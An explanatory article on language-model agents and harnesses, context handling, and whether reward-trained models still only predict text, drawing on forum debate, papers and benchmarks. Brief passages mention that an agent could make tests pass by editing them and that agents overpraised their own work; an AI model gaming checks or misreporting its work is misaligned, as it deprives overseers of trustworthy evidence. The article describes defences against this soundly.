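# Long-running language-model agents and the dispute over whether language models only predict continuations

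## What language models, tool calls and harnesses are

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Since about 2025, programmers have also used the models for long jobs, mostly writing and repairing software, by running them inside a harness. A harness is a program that calls the model in a loop, carries out the commands in its output and feeds the results back in. The model and its harness together make up an agent. People who use agents disagree about whether it is still accurate to describe the model as predicting how a text will continue.

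In about March 2026, a commenter on Hacker News, a discussion forum for programmers, argued that language models were no longer continuation predictors once developers began to reward them for solving problems. As evidence, the commenter said that agents could by then get through hundreds of tool calls (commands that the harness executes) on a non-trivial task, recover from their own mistakes, and write thousands of lines of working code. A second commenter replied that reward had made models considerably more capable in the areas where developers can apply it, but had not changed their nature. On this view, a model still predicts continuations of its training text, but now favours the ones that resemble reasoning steps and that earned reward in training. The second commenter added that the gain is narrow, since the same model might produce a working C compiler and then advise someone to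 walk to the car wash and leave the car at home.

Neither of them explained what "predicting continuations" would rule out. That depends on what a model does when it produces text and what the harness does with that text.

### Predicting the next token

Models read and emit text in tokens, units that are often a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, the network outputs one probability for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole text of *n* tokens is then the product of these step-by-step probabilities:

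$$P(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

For example, a model might give "The" a probability of 0.05 as the first word of a text, "cat" 0.01 after "The", and "sat" 0.2 after "The cat". It would then give the opening "The cat sat" a probability of 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.2, or one in ten thousand.

The formula is the chain rule of probability, which holds for every probability distribution over texts, including one that puts all its weight on correct mathematical proofs or on programs without bugs. So using next-token probabilities does not by itself limit how good a model's text can be. Any limit has to come from how well a particular network computes those probabilities.

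A program produces text by sampling, which means that it draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text. This procedure does not settle whether the network's internal state at one token already contains information about much later tokens.

Tokens can represent things other than words. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, remarked in a post that Willison (2024) reposted that the technology models streams of tokens, which could just as well be image patches, molecules or choices of action. Choices of action matter for agents because a tool call is one, written in tokens.

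### Pretraining and training by reward

The network learns its probabilities in training, which starts with pretraining. Developers run the network over a very large body of text and, at each position, adjust its internal numbers so that the token that came next receives a slightly higher probability. The result is a base model. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) calls 2018 to 2023 the era of this method, and attributes much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 to a millionfold increase in pretraining. Developers usually follow pretraining with instruction tuning, in which the model trains on example conversations so that it answers requests instead of extending them. The training method is mostly the same. As Dalvi points out in *LLMs Do Not Predict the Next Word*, developers usually score the model only on the reply and not on the user's half of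 the conversation, but the measure of error is the same and the model is still learning to predict the next token.

In reinforcement learning, or training by reward, the model produces its own attempts at a task, something scores them, and the training procedure makes the better-scored attempts more likely. No existing text has to supply the right next token. In mathematics and programming, the score often comes from an automatic check, such as whether the final answer is correct or a test passes, which engineers call a verifiable reward. *How reinforcement learning after next-token prediction facilitates learning*, by Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, credits training by prediction and then by reward with most of the recent advances in reasoning. This two-stage recipe is fairly new as a standard practice. Raschka's *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* describes GPT-4.5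 and Llama 4, two flagship models of early 2025, as conventional models trained without explicit reinforcement learning for reasoning. Much of the argument among the Hacker News commenters was about whether reward turns a model into a different sort of thing.

### The loop around the model

*Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026) gives the broadest definition of a harness, which is everything in an agent except the model. The core of it is a loop, and Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out how the loop runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

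1. The harness assembles a prompt. It contains standing instructions, a description of each available tool, notes on permissions and the current folder, and finally the user's request.
2. The model receives the prompt as tokens and samples new tokens after it.
3. If the new tokens contain a tool call, the harness executes it. It might run a shell command, edit a file or search the web.
4. The harness appends the call and its result to the prompt.
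5. The model receives the lengthened prompt, and the cycle repeats until its output contains no tool call, only a message for the user.

The model only outputs text in an agreed format, and ordinary software acts on that text, for example by opening a file or running a test. *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted agent service from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, in which the harness calls every tool with a name and an input and gets back a string of text. The harness can therefore treat a container on a server, a phone and a game emulator the same way. If the container crashes, the harness passes the failure to the model as an ordinary error message.

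Bolin writes that each request to the model in Codex is stateless. The server keeps no memory of the conversation between calls, so the harness sends the whole history every time. Because each prompt is an exact prefix of the next, the server can reuse its earlier computation on the shared part. This keeps the loop's total computation from growing with the square of its length. At the two-hundredth step of a job, the model's input is therefore one long document made up of instructions, the model's earlier output and whatever the tools returned. A tool-call chain is a sequence like this, in which each call depends on the results of earlier ones.

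A harness can also run an outer loop, which starts the agent again after it has stopped. *The coming loop*, an essay from June 2026, distinguishes this loop from the cycle of tool calls and results inside a coding agent. Jobs that last many hours tend to need something like the outer loop because the model's input is limited.

### Work that outgrows the context window

The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can process in one call, counting both the prompt and the new output. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill it, since every file and test log it reads goes into the prompt.

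The mildest remedy is to remove only what the agent can retrieve again. In tool-result clearing, as Anthropic describes it for developers, the harness deletes old results, such as the contents of a file, but keeps the record that the call took place. Compaction goes further and replaces the history with something shorter. Codex does this automatically once the token count passes a threshold. Early versions had the model write a summary and continued from that. The current version receives a short list of items from OpenAI's server, including an encrypted item that, according to Bolin, preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation.

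A context reset is more drastic than compaction. The harness clears the context window and starts a new session with only a written handoff from the earlier work. In a follow-up post on harness design, Anthropic reports that compaction was not enough for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wind up its work too early as the window filled. Anthropic's engineers called this "context anxiety", and it could persist after compaction because the session continued. Resets fixed the problem but required extra machinery and handoff notes containing everything the next session would need. A harness is partly built on guesses about what the current model can't do, and these can become outdated. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't have the habit, and *Scaling Managed Agents* says the resets had become "dead weight".

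A weakness of both summaries and resets is that they discard information before anyone knows what later steps will require. Anthropic's hosted service therefore keeps a complete log of events outside the context window, and the model can retrieve parts of it. More commonly, the agent writes notes to files.

The best-known design for this comes from Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025). The post compares a long project to one staffed by engineers working in shifts, who each arrive with no memory of the previous shift. Anthropic had asked Opus 4.5 to build a copy of the claude.ai website from a one-line request, over many context windows with compaction, and the runs went wrong in two ways. Often the agent tried to build the whole application at once and ran out of context partway. The next session then inherited a half-finished, undocumented feature and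 spent much of its effort guessing what had happened. Later in a project, a new session would find a fair amount of finished work and declare the job complete.

Their remedy gives the first session a different prompt from the rest. That session, called the initializer, writes a script that starts the development environment, a progress file that logs what each session did, a first entry in the version history, and a list of features that expands the user's short request. For the claude.ai copy, the list had more than 200 features, each with steps for checking it. The initializer marked them all as failing, so a later session that found the project half built would also see how much didn't work yet. Every later session runs as a coding agent, which finds its working folder, reads the progress notes, and does a limited amount of work. It has to leave the code clean enough for another developer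 to start on it right away. AI Engineer (2026), in notes from a conference, reports that the team stored the list as JSON, a strict data format, because its models overwrote JSON files less often than looser text files, though nothing in the format prevents it.

OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes a similar use of files in a 25-hour run on a design tool. A person had set up four files: a specification that fixed the target, a plan divided into milestones with a check for each, instructions on how to work, and a running record of status and decisions. The plan required the agent to repair any failed check before moving on.

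Two more parts of the harness, sub-agents and evaluators, involve extra calls to a model. A sub-agent is a separate session, with its own context window, that does one piece of the work. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* presents it as a way to isolate a specific task from the main session. An evaluator is a session that judges another session's work. Anthropic's engineers added one because agents praised their own work too readily, and they found it much easier to tune a separate evaluator to be sceptical than to make the builder critical of itself. In their later harness, a planner expands the request, a generator builds the application, and the evaluator clicks through it as a user would and sends back a list of faults. The three communicate by writing and reading files.

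An evaluator of this kind is still a language model, so it is unreliable in the same ways. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* calls such checks inferential and distinguishes them from computational checks, such as tests and type checkers, which run in seconds or less and return the same result each time. The distinction matters when working out where a correction came from.

### A short chain, call by call

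Suppose a program has a function, `page_count`, that should return the number of pages needed to show a list of items. Two tests check that, at three items per page, ten items need four pages and nine items need three. The user's request is to fix `pages.py` so that both tests pass. The example is invented, but each row follows the loop that Bolin describes.

| Step | Text from the model | Text from the environment |
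|---|---|---|
| 1 | Call: run the tests | Ten items: failed, expected 4, got 3. Nine items: passed. |
| 2 | Call: read `pages.py` | `return items // per_page` |
| 3 | "The division drops the last, partly filled page." Call: change the line to `return items // per_page + 1` | File saved. |
| 4 | Call: run the tests | Ten items: passed. Nine items: failed, expected 3, got 4. |
| 5 | "Adding one is wrong when the items fill the pages exactly." Call: change the line to `return (items + per_page - 1) // per_page` | File saved. |
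| 6 | Call: run the tests | Ten items: passed. Nine items: passed. |
| 7 | "Both tests pass now; the function rounds up." No call, so the loop ends. | |

(The sign `//` stands for division that discards the remainder, so that ten divided by three gives three.)

The edit at step 3 is a mistake, and the agent recovers from it, which is one of the three abilities the Hacker News commenter cited. Between the wrong edit and the right one, the test program added a line to the context reporting that nine items had produced four pages, and the model's probabilities at step 5 are conditioned on that line. Without the test run at step 4, the chain might well have ended with the wrong edit and a message claiming success. The agent repaired its mistake using external feedback, meaning information from outside the model, so the example doesn't show whether the model could have found the fault by rereading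 its own work.

One can write the division of labour as an extension of the earlier formula. Let *a* stand for the model's text at each step, *o* for the result that comes back, and *h* for everything in the context before that step. The probability of the whole record is

$$P(\text{record}) = \prod_{k} P_{\text{model}}(a_k \mid h_k)\; P_{\text{env}}(o_k \mid h_k, a_k)$$

and the model supplies only the left-hand factor. For a test run the right-hand factor is close to trivial, because the code either passes or it doesn't. But no amount of fluency on the model's part can change it. Codex keeps the two sources apart in its own records too: the model's reasoning and its calls are items of one type each, and the output of a call is an item of another.

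The model could have made the tests pass by editing them. To prevent this, Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop* advises programmers to have the failing test written and committed before the repair begins, and to block the agent from changing it, so that a pass is evidence about the code.

### Four senses of "continuation predictor"

Calling a language model a "continuation predictor" to dismiss it means that it only estimates what text comes next, which combines several claims. *Against LLM reductionism* argues similarly that "just autocomplete" is partly true but also suggests other ideas, such as that the model has only memorised or can't generalise, which need separate evidence. The argument over agents is easier to follow if we separate four claims, about the model's output, its training, its behaviour and its mechanism.

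The output claim is that the model emits next-token probabilities. This is true of an ordinary token-by-token model, and anyone who can inspect the network's last layer and the sampling program can check it. It remains true however capable the model is. Step 5 in the table consists of sampled tokens, and so would a flawless ten-million-line operating system written by the model, because the chain rule applies to both texts. The claim would be false only for a different design, such as a model that drafts a whole passage at once and then refines it. The output claim therefore gives no reason to expect a long chain of tool calls to fail, and a successful chain doesn't count against the claim.

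Whether developers trained a model to predict text is a historical question, which can be answered from records of the training data, the measure of error and the order of the training stages. Developers do train base models to predict text. *Next token prediction is a misleading term* holds that the phrase refers to base training in the first place. dilap, another Hacker News commenter of March 2026, thought the description fair only for base models, given all the other training that a model like Claude Opus 4.6 receives. A model with a reward stage is trained both to predict text and with rewards, so "trained only to predict text" is false of it.

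The claim about behaviour, that the model acts as its training text would continue, is harder to settle. Testing it means comparing what the model does with what that text would lead one to expect. Useful evidence comes from problems unlike anything in the text, cases where the usual written answer is wrong, and comparisons of one model before and after training by reward. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu et al., 2026) makes such before-and-after comparisons and finds that the gains carry over unevenly to other domains, which suggests that no single answer will hold for all of a model's behaviour. The claim also needs to specify which text it refers to. The web contains many records in which a programmer adds one, sees a test fail and then rounds up properly. The chain in the table is what one would expect from either a good continuation of such records or competent debugging, so observing it can't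 settle which it is.

The mechanism claim is that the computation inside the network amounts to nothing beyond the statistics of text. Neither the model's output nor its training history settles this, so evidence has to come largely from looking inside the network. For example, researchers can read a variable's value off the network's internal activity, then alter that activity and see whether the output changes to match. *Against LLM reductionism* points to work suggesting that models can learn general algorithms and can hold representations of the world similar to those people use. According to dilap, a model trained on the writing of mathematicians would have to get good at thinking like a mathematician in order to predict it well. This conjecture about what prediction requires could be wrong, but it shows how someone can accept the training claim in full and still reject the mechanism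 claim. The mechanism claim is also somewhat vague, since everything a network learns from text depends on the statistics of that text in some way. To be testable, it has to exclude something definite, such as an internal record of what a program's variables hold at a given line.

The two people in the original exchange were therefore not quite contradicting each other, and they agreed about the output. The one who wanted to retire the label argued that because the training had changed, the behaviour had too. The one who defended it accepted that the training had changed, but held that the behaviour is still continuation and that the underlying process is copying rather than learning. The label also describes the model, whereas all three disputed abilities belong to agents. In the chain above, for example, the test program rather than the model caught the wrong edit.

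## The view that agents still only continue text

People who think agents still only continue text can accept that the agents work. Their argument starts with the agent loop, which adds tool calls and their results as text to one growing document. The model samples tokens to continue that document at the two-hundredth call, just as it did at the first.

On this view, an agent's record resembles the debugging records that programmers have put online in enormous numbers, such as bug reports with error messages, forum threads where the first fix fails and the third works, and version histories in which one change repairs the damage from the last. In these records, a diagnosis and another attempt usually follow a failed test, so a model that continues the record well will produce them too. The same account covers large programs, since the training text contains whole repositories, which also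 have a typical order and shape.

The continuation can combine patterns from different passages rather than copy a single one. A model could join a common way of paginating a list to a common way of reading a test log without having seen the two together. The compiler engineer Chris Lattner calls such models "distribution followers".

Training by reward seems to be the obvious objection to this view, because the model learns from its own attempts. The Hacker News commenter who defended the label replied that reward only changes which continuations the model is likely to produce, and that the steps still come from the training text. If so, the gains should stay close to the domains where developers can score answers, and the commenter thought they mostly do. Hu et al. found that gains transfer unevenly to other domains, which gives this some support but also shows that some gains do transfer.

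The first half of the case, that tool calls and their results are all text, is only the output claim, which sets no limit on ability. (Yann LeCun's argument that errors accumulate with each token is about error rates, which need their own evidence.) So the case depends on the second half, the claim that an agent behaves as one would expect from its training text.

### Stochastic parrots

The best-known argument against crediting language models with understanding appears in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by the linguist Emily Bender, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and two co-authors. The paper describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by how those forms combine and without reference to what they mean. Much of the paper is about problems with very large models, such as their energy use and the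 prejudices they pick up from web text. The parrot argument explains why fluent output misleads people. Listeners are used to working out what a speaker is trying to get across. They do the same with a model's text out of habit, and so supply the meaning themselves.

Bender and Alexander Koller had set out the reasoning a year earlier, in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). One of their examples is a model trained only on all the Java code on GitHub, with no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs. They thought it unreasonable to expect such a model to execute a program, because it would have seen only the form of the code. Bender was no less critical in *The AI Con* (2025), where she and the sociologist Alex Hanna call chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines".

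Coding agents no longer meet the conditions of the Java example. An agent can run a program and read its output, and developers who train models with reinforcement learning use such results to score the models' attempts. Bender and Koller allowed that a system with more than form to learn from might learn some meaning. Much of a program's meaning is what it does when it runs, so the argument from form alone is now much weaker for code. It is stronger for tasks such as writing a letter of condolence, where the agent has no test to run.

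The parrot argument also predicts few specific failures. A system could in principle combine linguistic forms well enough to pass every test, and a defender of the argument could still hold that it meant nothing by them. The argument is mostly about mechanism, so a long and successful agent run doesn't easily confirm or refute it.

### Sutton's objection: no goal and no consequences

The commenter who defended the label also thought that human-level intelligence would require predicting the world instead of predicting training samples. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and winner of the 2024 Turing Award, made a fuller argument of this kind in Patel's *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview from September 2025. He said that a language model can predict what a person would say but not what will happen.

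Sutton's argument depends on the idea of a goal. In reinforcement learning the right action is the one that brings reward, so an agent can act on a belief about what to do and find out whether it was correct. A model that learns from text gets a situation and what a person did in it. This training sets no goal that would make one continuation right and another wrong, so in his view there is no truth for the model's knowledge to be about. For the same reason he rejects the common defence that pretraining gives a model a good prior, or starting point, for learning from experience later. A prior has to be a first guess at something, and he thinks pretraining doesn't define what is being guessed.

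Patel proposed that next-token prediction is a goal. Sutton replied that it isn't a substantive one, because predicting incoming tokens doesn't influence them. Earlier in the interview, Patel had described models that abandon one approach to a maths problem halfway through and start another, which looks like a response to surprise. Sutton answered that the next token is the model's own action, not a prediction of how the world will respond, and that the model won't change if the response is unexpected.

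Sutton means a lasting change. An agent does change course within a session, as the one in the `page_count` chain did after the second test run. But the network's weights stay the same, and a new session starts without what the agent learned unless it has someone's notes to read. Sutton thinks this matters because any real job involves many details, such as one client's preferences, that developers can't put into the training data in advance.

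When Patel brought up models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton agreed that in mathematics a system can have the goal of finding a proof. He considered mathematics different because working out the consequences of assumptions is a matter of computation, whereas a system has to learn about the physical world from what happens in it. Programming against a set of tests seems mostly similar to mathematics in this respect, since a program either passes or fails and developers can reward passing. If so, his objection that language models lack goals is strong against base models but fairly weak against the reward-trained models in coding harnesses. His objection that models stop learning once in use applies to both.

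In a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argued that imitation is just reinforcement learning with a very short horizon, in which each episode is one token long. He also compared human text to fossil fuels, which aren't renewable but didn't lead civilisation to a dead end. The first argument doesn't address Sutton's point about influence, because in pretraining the model's guess doesn't change the next token of the text. Patel still expects the systems that eventually replace language models to follow Sutton's vision.

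### Likely and unlikely answers

The claim that "it was in the training data" is hard to test as people usually use it, because it fits any result. They can explain an agent's success by saying the text contained something like the task, and its failure by saying the text didn't. Sutton faced a version of this problem when Patel asked him about generalisation, and admitted that people have to guess what the models have read. The claim isn't worth much unless people use it to make a prediction in advance that could turn out false.

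In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked what quirks a model should show on other tasks after being trained to predict the next word of internet text. They predicted that models would do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text than when it is an unlikely one, even on tasks where likelihood has nothing to do with correctness. They also expected models to do better on common tasks than on equally simple rare ones, and expected the likelihood of the input to affect performance somewhat less than the likelihood of the answer.

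"Embers of Autoregression" tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. One was the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of one, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". Moving every letter back by the same number of places decodes the message, and this works equally well for any shift and any message.

The researchers varied the likelihood of the hidden message using three sets of sentences. The likely set was 100 sentences from an online news service. For the middle set, they replaced some words with improbable ones of the same length, giving sentences like "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" For the unlikely set, they shuffled all but the first and last words of the middle set's sentences, giving sentences like "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

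GPT-4 decoded 51% of shift-cipher messages when the answer was likely text and 13% when it was unlikely. It was also much better with a shift of thirteen, which people use online to hide spoilers, than with a shift of two. Its mistakes were often fluent. It decoded one message, with a shift of twelve, as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" when the correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning". When it had to put a reversed list of words back in order, it scored 97% for likely answers and 53% for unlikely ones. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports a larger gap in counting. GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because people write the number 30 more often.

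McCoy and colleagues explain the effect with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})\; P(\text{output})$$

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate message fits the cipher text, and the second measures how likely that message is as a piece of writing. Only one message fits, so with perfect knowledge of the cipher, the first factor would be zero for all the others and the second wouldn't matter. But a network's estimates are imperfect. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that it gives the true message a fit of 0.9 and a wrong one a fit of 0.01, but the wrong one is a thousand times more likely as English. The wrong message then scores about eleven times higher. The researchers claim only that the network should behave as if it did this calculation, without claiming that it does.

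This is evidence for the behaviour claim in particular. The decoding procedure does not depend on how likely the text is, judged by the training text, so a model that simply followed the procedure would do about as well on the shuffled sentences as on the news. GPT-4 did much worse on the shuffled sentences, as the continuation account predicted.

However, the result shows that likelihood influences the answers, not that nothing else does. The shuffled sentences have practically no precedent, so a system that could only produce likely text should have decoded almost none of them and put almost none of the unlikely lists back in order. GPT-4 decoded 13% of the sentences and correctly reordered more than half of the lists. The researchers similarly claim only that some things are harder for these models than others. They also used plain prompts and left the effect of instruction tuning for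 later work.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested whether the effect persists in OpenAI's o1, which was trained by reward to reason step by step. They gave its preview version some of the same tasks. On the cipher, its accuracy rose from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. It also used more reasoning tokens when the answer was unlikely. The gap in accuracy between common and rare tasks had almost closed. The model formed acronyms from the second letters of words, a rare task, with 99.9% accuracy, against 100% for first letters, though it used far more tokens on the rare version. When the researchers made the tasks harder, for instance by having it sort words that all began with the same letter, it again did better on the common version.

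o1's accuracy still depended on the likelihood of the answer, which suggests that reward had not turned it into something entirely different. But 47% accuracy on near-nonsense would be surprising if reward had only refined the model. The researchers suggest that likelihood might influence o1 both when it writes each reasoning step and when it chooses between lines of reasoning, where it may favour the one with the more plausible-looking answer.

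For newer models, a counting test gives a weaker hint. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, gave 205 models strings of identical items and asked how many items each contained. Wherever they could locate a limit, the model lost count abruptly. The median limit was 50 items, and the best model's was 627. With reasoning switched on, models used a median of 224 times as many tokens, but the median limit did not change.

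Past the limit, many wrong answers were round numbers, similar to GPT-4's preference for 30 over 29. Dai and Fan don't make that comparison, and people who have lost count also guess round numbers. Other answers were off by exactly one hundred. Gemini 3.7 Flash still made this error when it had to write the number in words, so a habit of writing familiar numerals doesn't explain it. Dai and Fan explain the errors by memory, since a count depends on every item but no single token in the text records it.

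An agent can avoid the problem by having a program count the items, at least if they are already in a file. If the model has to copy them into the tool call itself, it may still fail when there are too many. The two models that Dai and Fan tested on copying reproduced the string exactly up to a few hundred items and then began to make errors.

### Walking to the car wash

The defender on Hacker News used the car-wash question, which spread on social media in February 2026, to show how uneven the models' ability is. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away, and the model has to say whether they should walk or drive. Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, asked each model once, and 11 of the 53 correctly recommended driving. In ten further runs per model, only five models were right every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini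 3 Pro and Grok-4. GPT-5 was right in seven runs, and 33 models were wrong in all ten.

The test comes from a company that sells access to models, and it used each provider's default settings, which can affect the answers. One Hacker News user got correct answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 with reasoning switched on, though each had failed all ten of Wunderlich's runs. The same user still got the answer "walk" from GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting.

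The continuation view offers an explanation for this error. According to *BrainBench* (2026), walking is the sensible choice in most situations where the destination is close, and this dominant pattern overrides a fact that the model has but doesn't use. Experiments with prompts fit this explanation, since whether the model used the fact depended heavily on the text before its answer. In Jo's *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no correct answers in 20 trials of the bare question, but got 85% right when the prompt made it describe the situation and the task before answering. In a follow-up on Sonnet 4.6, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the same instructions produced 100 correct answers out of 100 on their own and at most 30% inside a long production prompt.

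Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Model Says Walk* that a correct "drive" isn't very good evidence either. A model might answer "drive" because the car has to be there, or just because it favours driving as the safe answer. Asking about a trip to the car wash to buy a gift card, which doesn't require the car, would separate the two. The researchers first measured how strongly seven open-weight models leaned towards walking or driving at distances from ten metres to 100 kilometres. If the need for the car alone determined the answer, distance would make no difference. In all seven, the preference for walking weakened with distance much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, and the need for the car only shifted the whole curve towards driving. Six of the models switched to driving between 200 metres and three kilometres.

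They then wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit removes the hidden constraint. In one pair, "couch" becomes "lamp", which is light enough to carry. A model's selectivity is how often it chooses the more demanding option when the constraint applies, minus how often it does so when the constraint has been removed.

| | Constraint applies | Constraint removed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
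| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Opus 4.6 caught every constraint, but in nearly a fifth of its answers it applied one that didn't exist. The human scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the questions, but the best models still come close to them. A system that only matched "short distance" to "walk" would score near zero, so the constraint clearly affects the models' answers.

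The original question is no longer a good test of new models, because it has circulated widely and may be in their training data. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,145 new traps of a similar kind, such as paying with a photograph of banknotes. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the twelve models tested, avoiding 54.8% of the traps, while GPT-5.5 avoided 45.5%. The researchers kept questions that had made a strong model fail, so these results don't show everyday error rates. The models could often supply the relevant fact when asked about it without the misleading task.

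All this supports the commenter's point that skill at programming doesn't guarantee good sense about errands, but it doesn't show that the programming is copying, which would require evidence about programs. People make mistakes about errands too. A data company put the original question to 10,000 people for Wunderlich, and 28.5% chose to walk. Psychologists have long known that people accept bad arguments more readily when they find the conclusion believable, and Lampinen and colleagues (2024) report similar effects in language models. If errors that follow familiar patterns showed that a system only continues text, they would show it of people too. The comparison with people does less to explain away the cipher result, because a person who can decode a message with a shift of thirteen can usually decode one with a shift of twelve, even if the message is an unlikely one.

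## The view that training by reward has made models something else

A model that predicted text perfectly would reproduce people's mistakes as often as people make them. Suppose that six in ten programmers who meet the `page_count` bug first add one to the result, as the agent did (the figure is invented). A model that predicts programmers' text well would make that edit in about six attempts out of ten. If developers reward the model only when both tests pass, training pushes the probability of the edit towards zero. The model then fixes the program more often, but it predicts what programmers write less accurately.

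People who think reward has made models something else argue from this difference that each token from a reward-trained model is an action. The token has a high probability because similar choices led to success in training, whether or not anyone would have written it. In *Next token prediction is a misleading term*, the blogger Boris the Brave writes that there is "no meaningful sense" in which a model is still trying to predict particular tokens after reinforcement learning. The blogger compares the model to a driver who takes one turn at a time but picks the turns to reach a destination. A list of the turns reveals little about how the driver planned the route.

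Dalvi makes a similar comparison with the chess program AlphaZero, which outputs a probability for each possible move. Training adjusts those probabilities according to the results of its games. A language model's output has the same form whether developers train it on web text or by scoring its outputs, so Dalvi concludes that it is basically a machine that outputs tokens, which developers can train for prediction or for something else. The comparison leaves out that AlphaZero learned without human games, while a language model has already learned from human text when reward training begins. Much of the dispute is about how much reward training then changes the model.

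The argument is older than today's coding agents. *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*, a summer 2024 essay in The New Atlantis, granted that models were still predicting the next word, but argued that this description would become less helpful as reinforcement learning took up more of the training.

### One decision or many

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Every language model, including a base model, fits this definition if the text so far counts as the situation and the next token as the action. Calling a model a policy therefore does little to show that training by reward has made it something else. The difference with agents is the kind of problem they are trained to solve.

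*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 500 works, describes training a chatbot on people's preferences as a decision problem with a single step, and training an agent as a partially observable Markov decision process, which runs over many steps. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and the action, and "partially observable" means that the agent never sees the whole state.

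| | One-step problem | Many-step problem |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | A prompt | The state *s* of an environment, such as every file and running program on a machine |
| What the model receives | The whole prompt | An observation *o* of part of the state, such as the output of one command |
| Action *a* | A complete reply | A message or a tool call |
| What follows | The episode ends | The environment moves to a new state with probability *P*(*s*′ given *s* and *a*) |
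| Reward | One score for the reply | A score for finishing the task, sometimes with smaller scores for progress |

In the one-step problem, training maximises the average score of a reply. In the many-step problem, it maximises the average total reward over a whole run τ:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[R(s_0, a_0) + \gamma R(s_1, a_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2, a_2) + \dots\right]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, π for the policy they produce, and γ for a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

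Because the agent sees only part of the state, some actions are useful only for the information they return. In the earlier example, reading `pages.py` did not fix anything, but the agent could hardly have made a sensible edit without it. Such actions are useless in a one-step problem, because the episode ends before the model can use what it found.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat language models in agents as policies that learn rather than as static generators of text. The formal difference is real, but it is between tasks, and a model could in principle do well on a many-step task just by continuing records of similar tasks. The case for calling its tokens actions therefore depends more on the training objective than on the task.

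### The two objectives side by side

Pretraining maximises the likelihood of given text. If *D* is the collection of existing texts, the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

Training by reward maximises the expected score of the model's own attempts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(\tau)\right]$$

The likelihood objective is highest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If a quarter of the texts continue in a certain way, the model does best by giving that continuation a probability of one quarter. Expected reward does not depend on matching frequencies, and it rises whenever probability moves from attempts that fail to attempts that succeed. The reward also applies to the attempt as a whole, so no single token has a right answer.

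The adjustments that training makes to the network differ less than the objectives do. REINFORCE, one of the earliest methods of this kind, changes the weights in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[(R(\tau) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)\right]$$

where *b* is a baseline, often an average score, that makes the estimate less noisy. The term on the right is the adjustment that pretraining would make if the attempt were a text in its collection. The term on the left sets its size and its sign, so an attempt that scores below the baseline becomes less likely. Tsilivis and colleagues accordingly describe the method as guess-and-check, with a next-token prediction loss that weights each attempt by its reward. Someone who thinks models are still predictors can point to the loss. Someone who thinks they aren't can point out that the text is the model's own and that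 the score decides whether to imitate it or avoid it.

### How one result reaches hundreds of tool calls

Agents often receive a reward only once, at the end of a task. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), for example, defines its tasks with a single reward for completion. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of several hundred earlier calls contributed to the reward.

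The simplest method doesn't try to work it out. The probability of an agent's record is a product of factors from the model and factors from the environment, as in the formula for the `page_count` chain. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The environment's terms don't depend on the network's weights, so they vanish when one asks how a change in the weights would affect the total:

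$$\nabla_\theta \log P(\text{record}) = \sum_k \nabla_\theta \log P_{\text{model}}(a_k \mid h_k)$$

Every call in the run gets the same multiplier, the final score minus the baseline. Developers don't need a mathematical model of the compiler or the test suite to train an agent that uses them.

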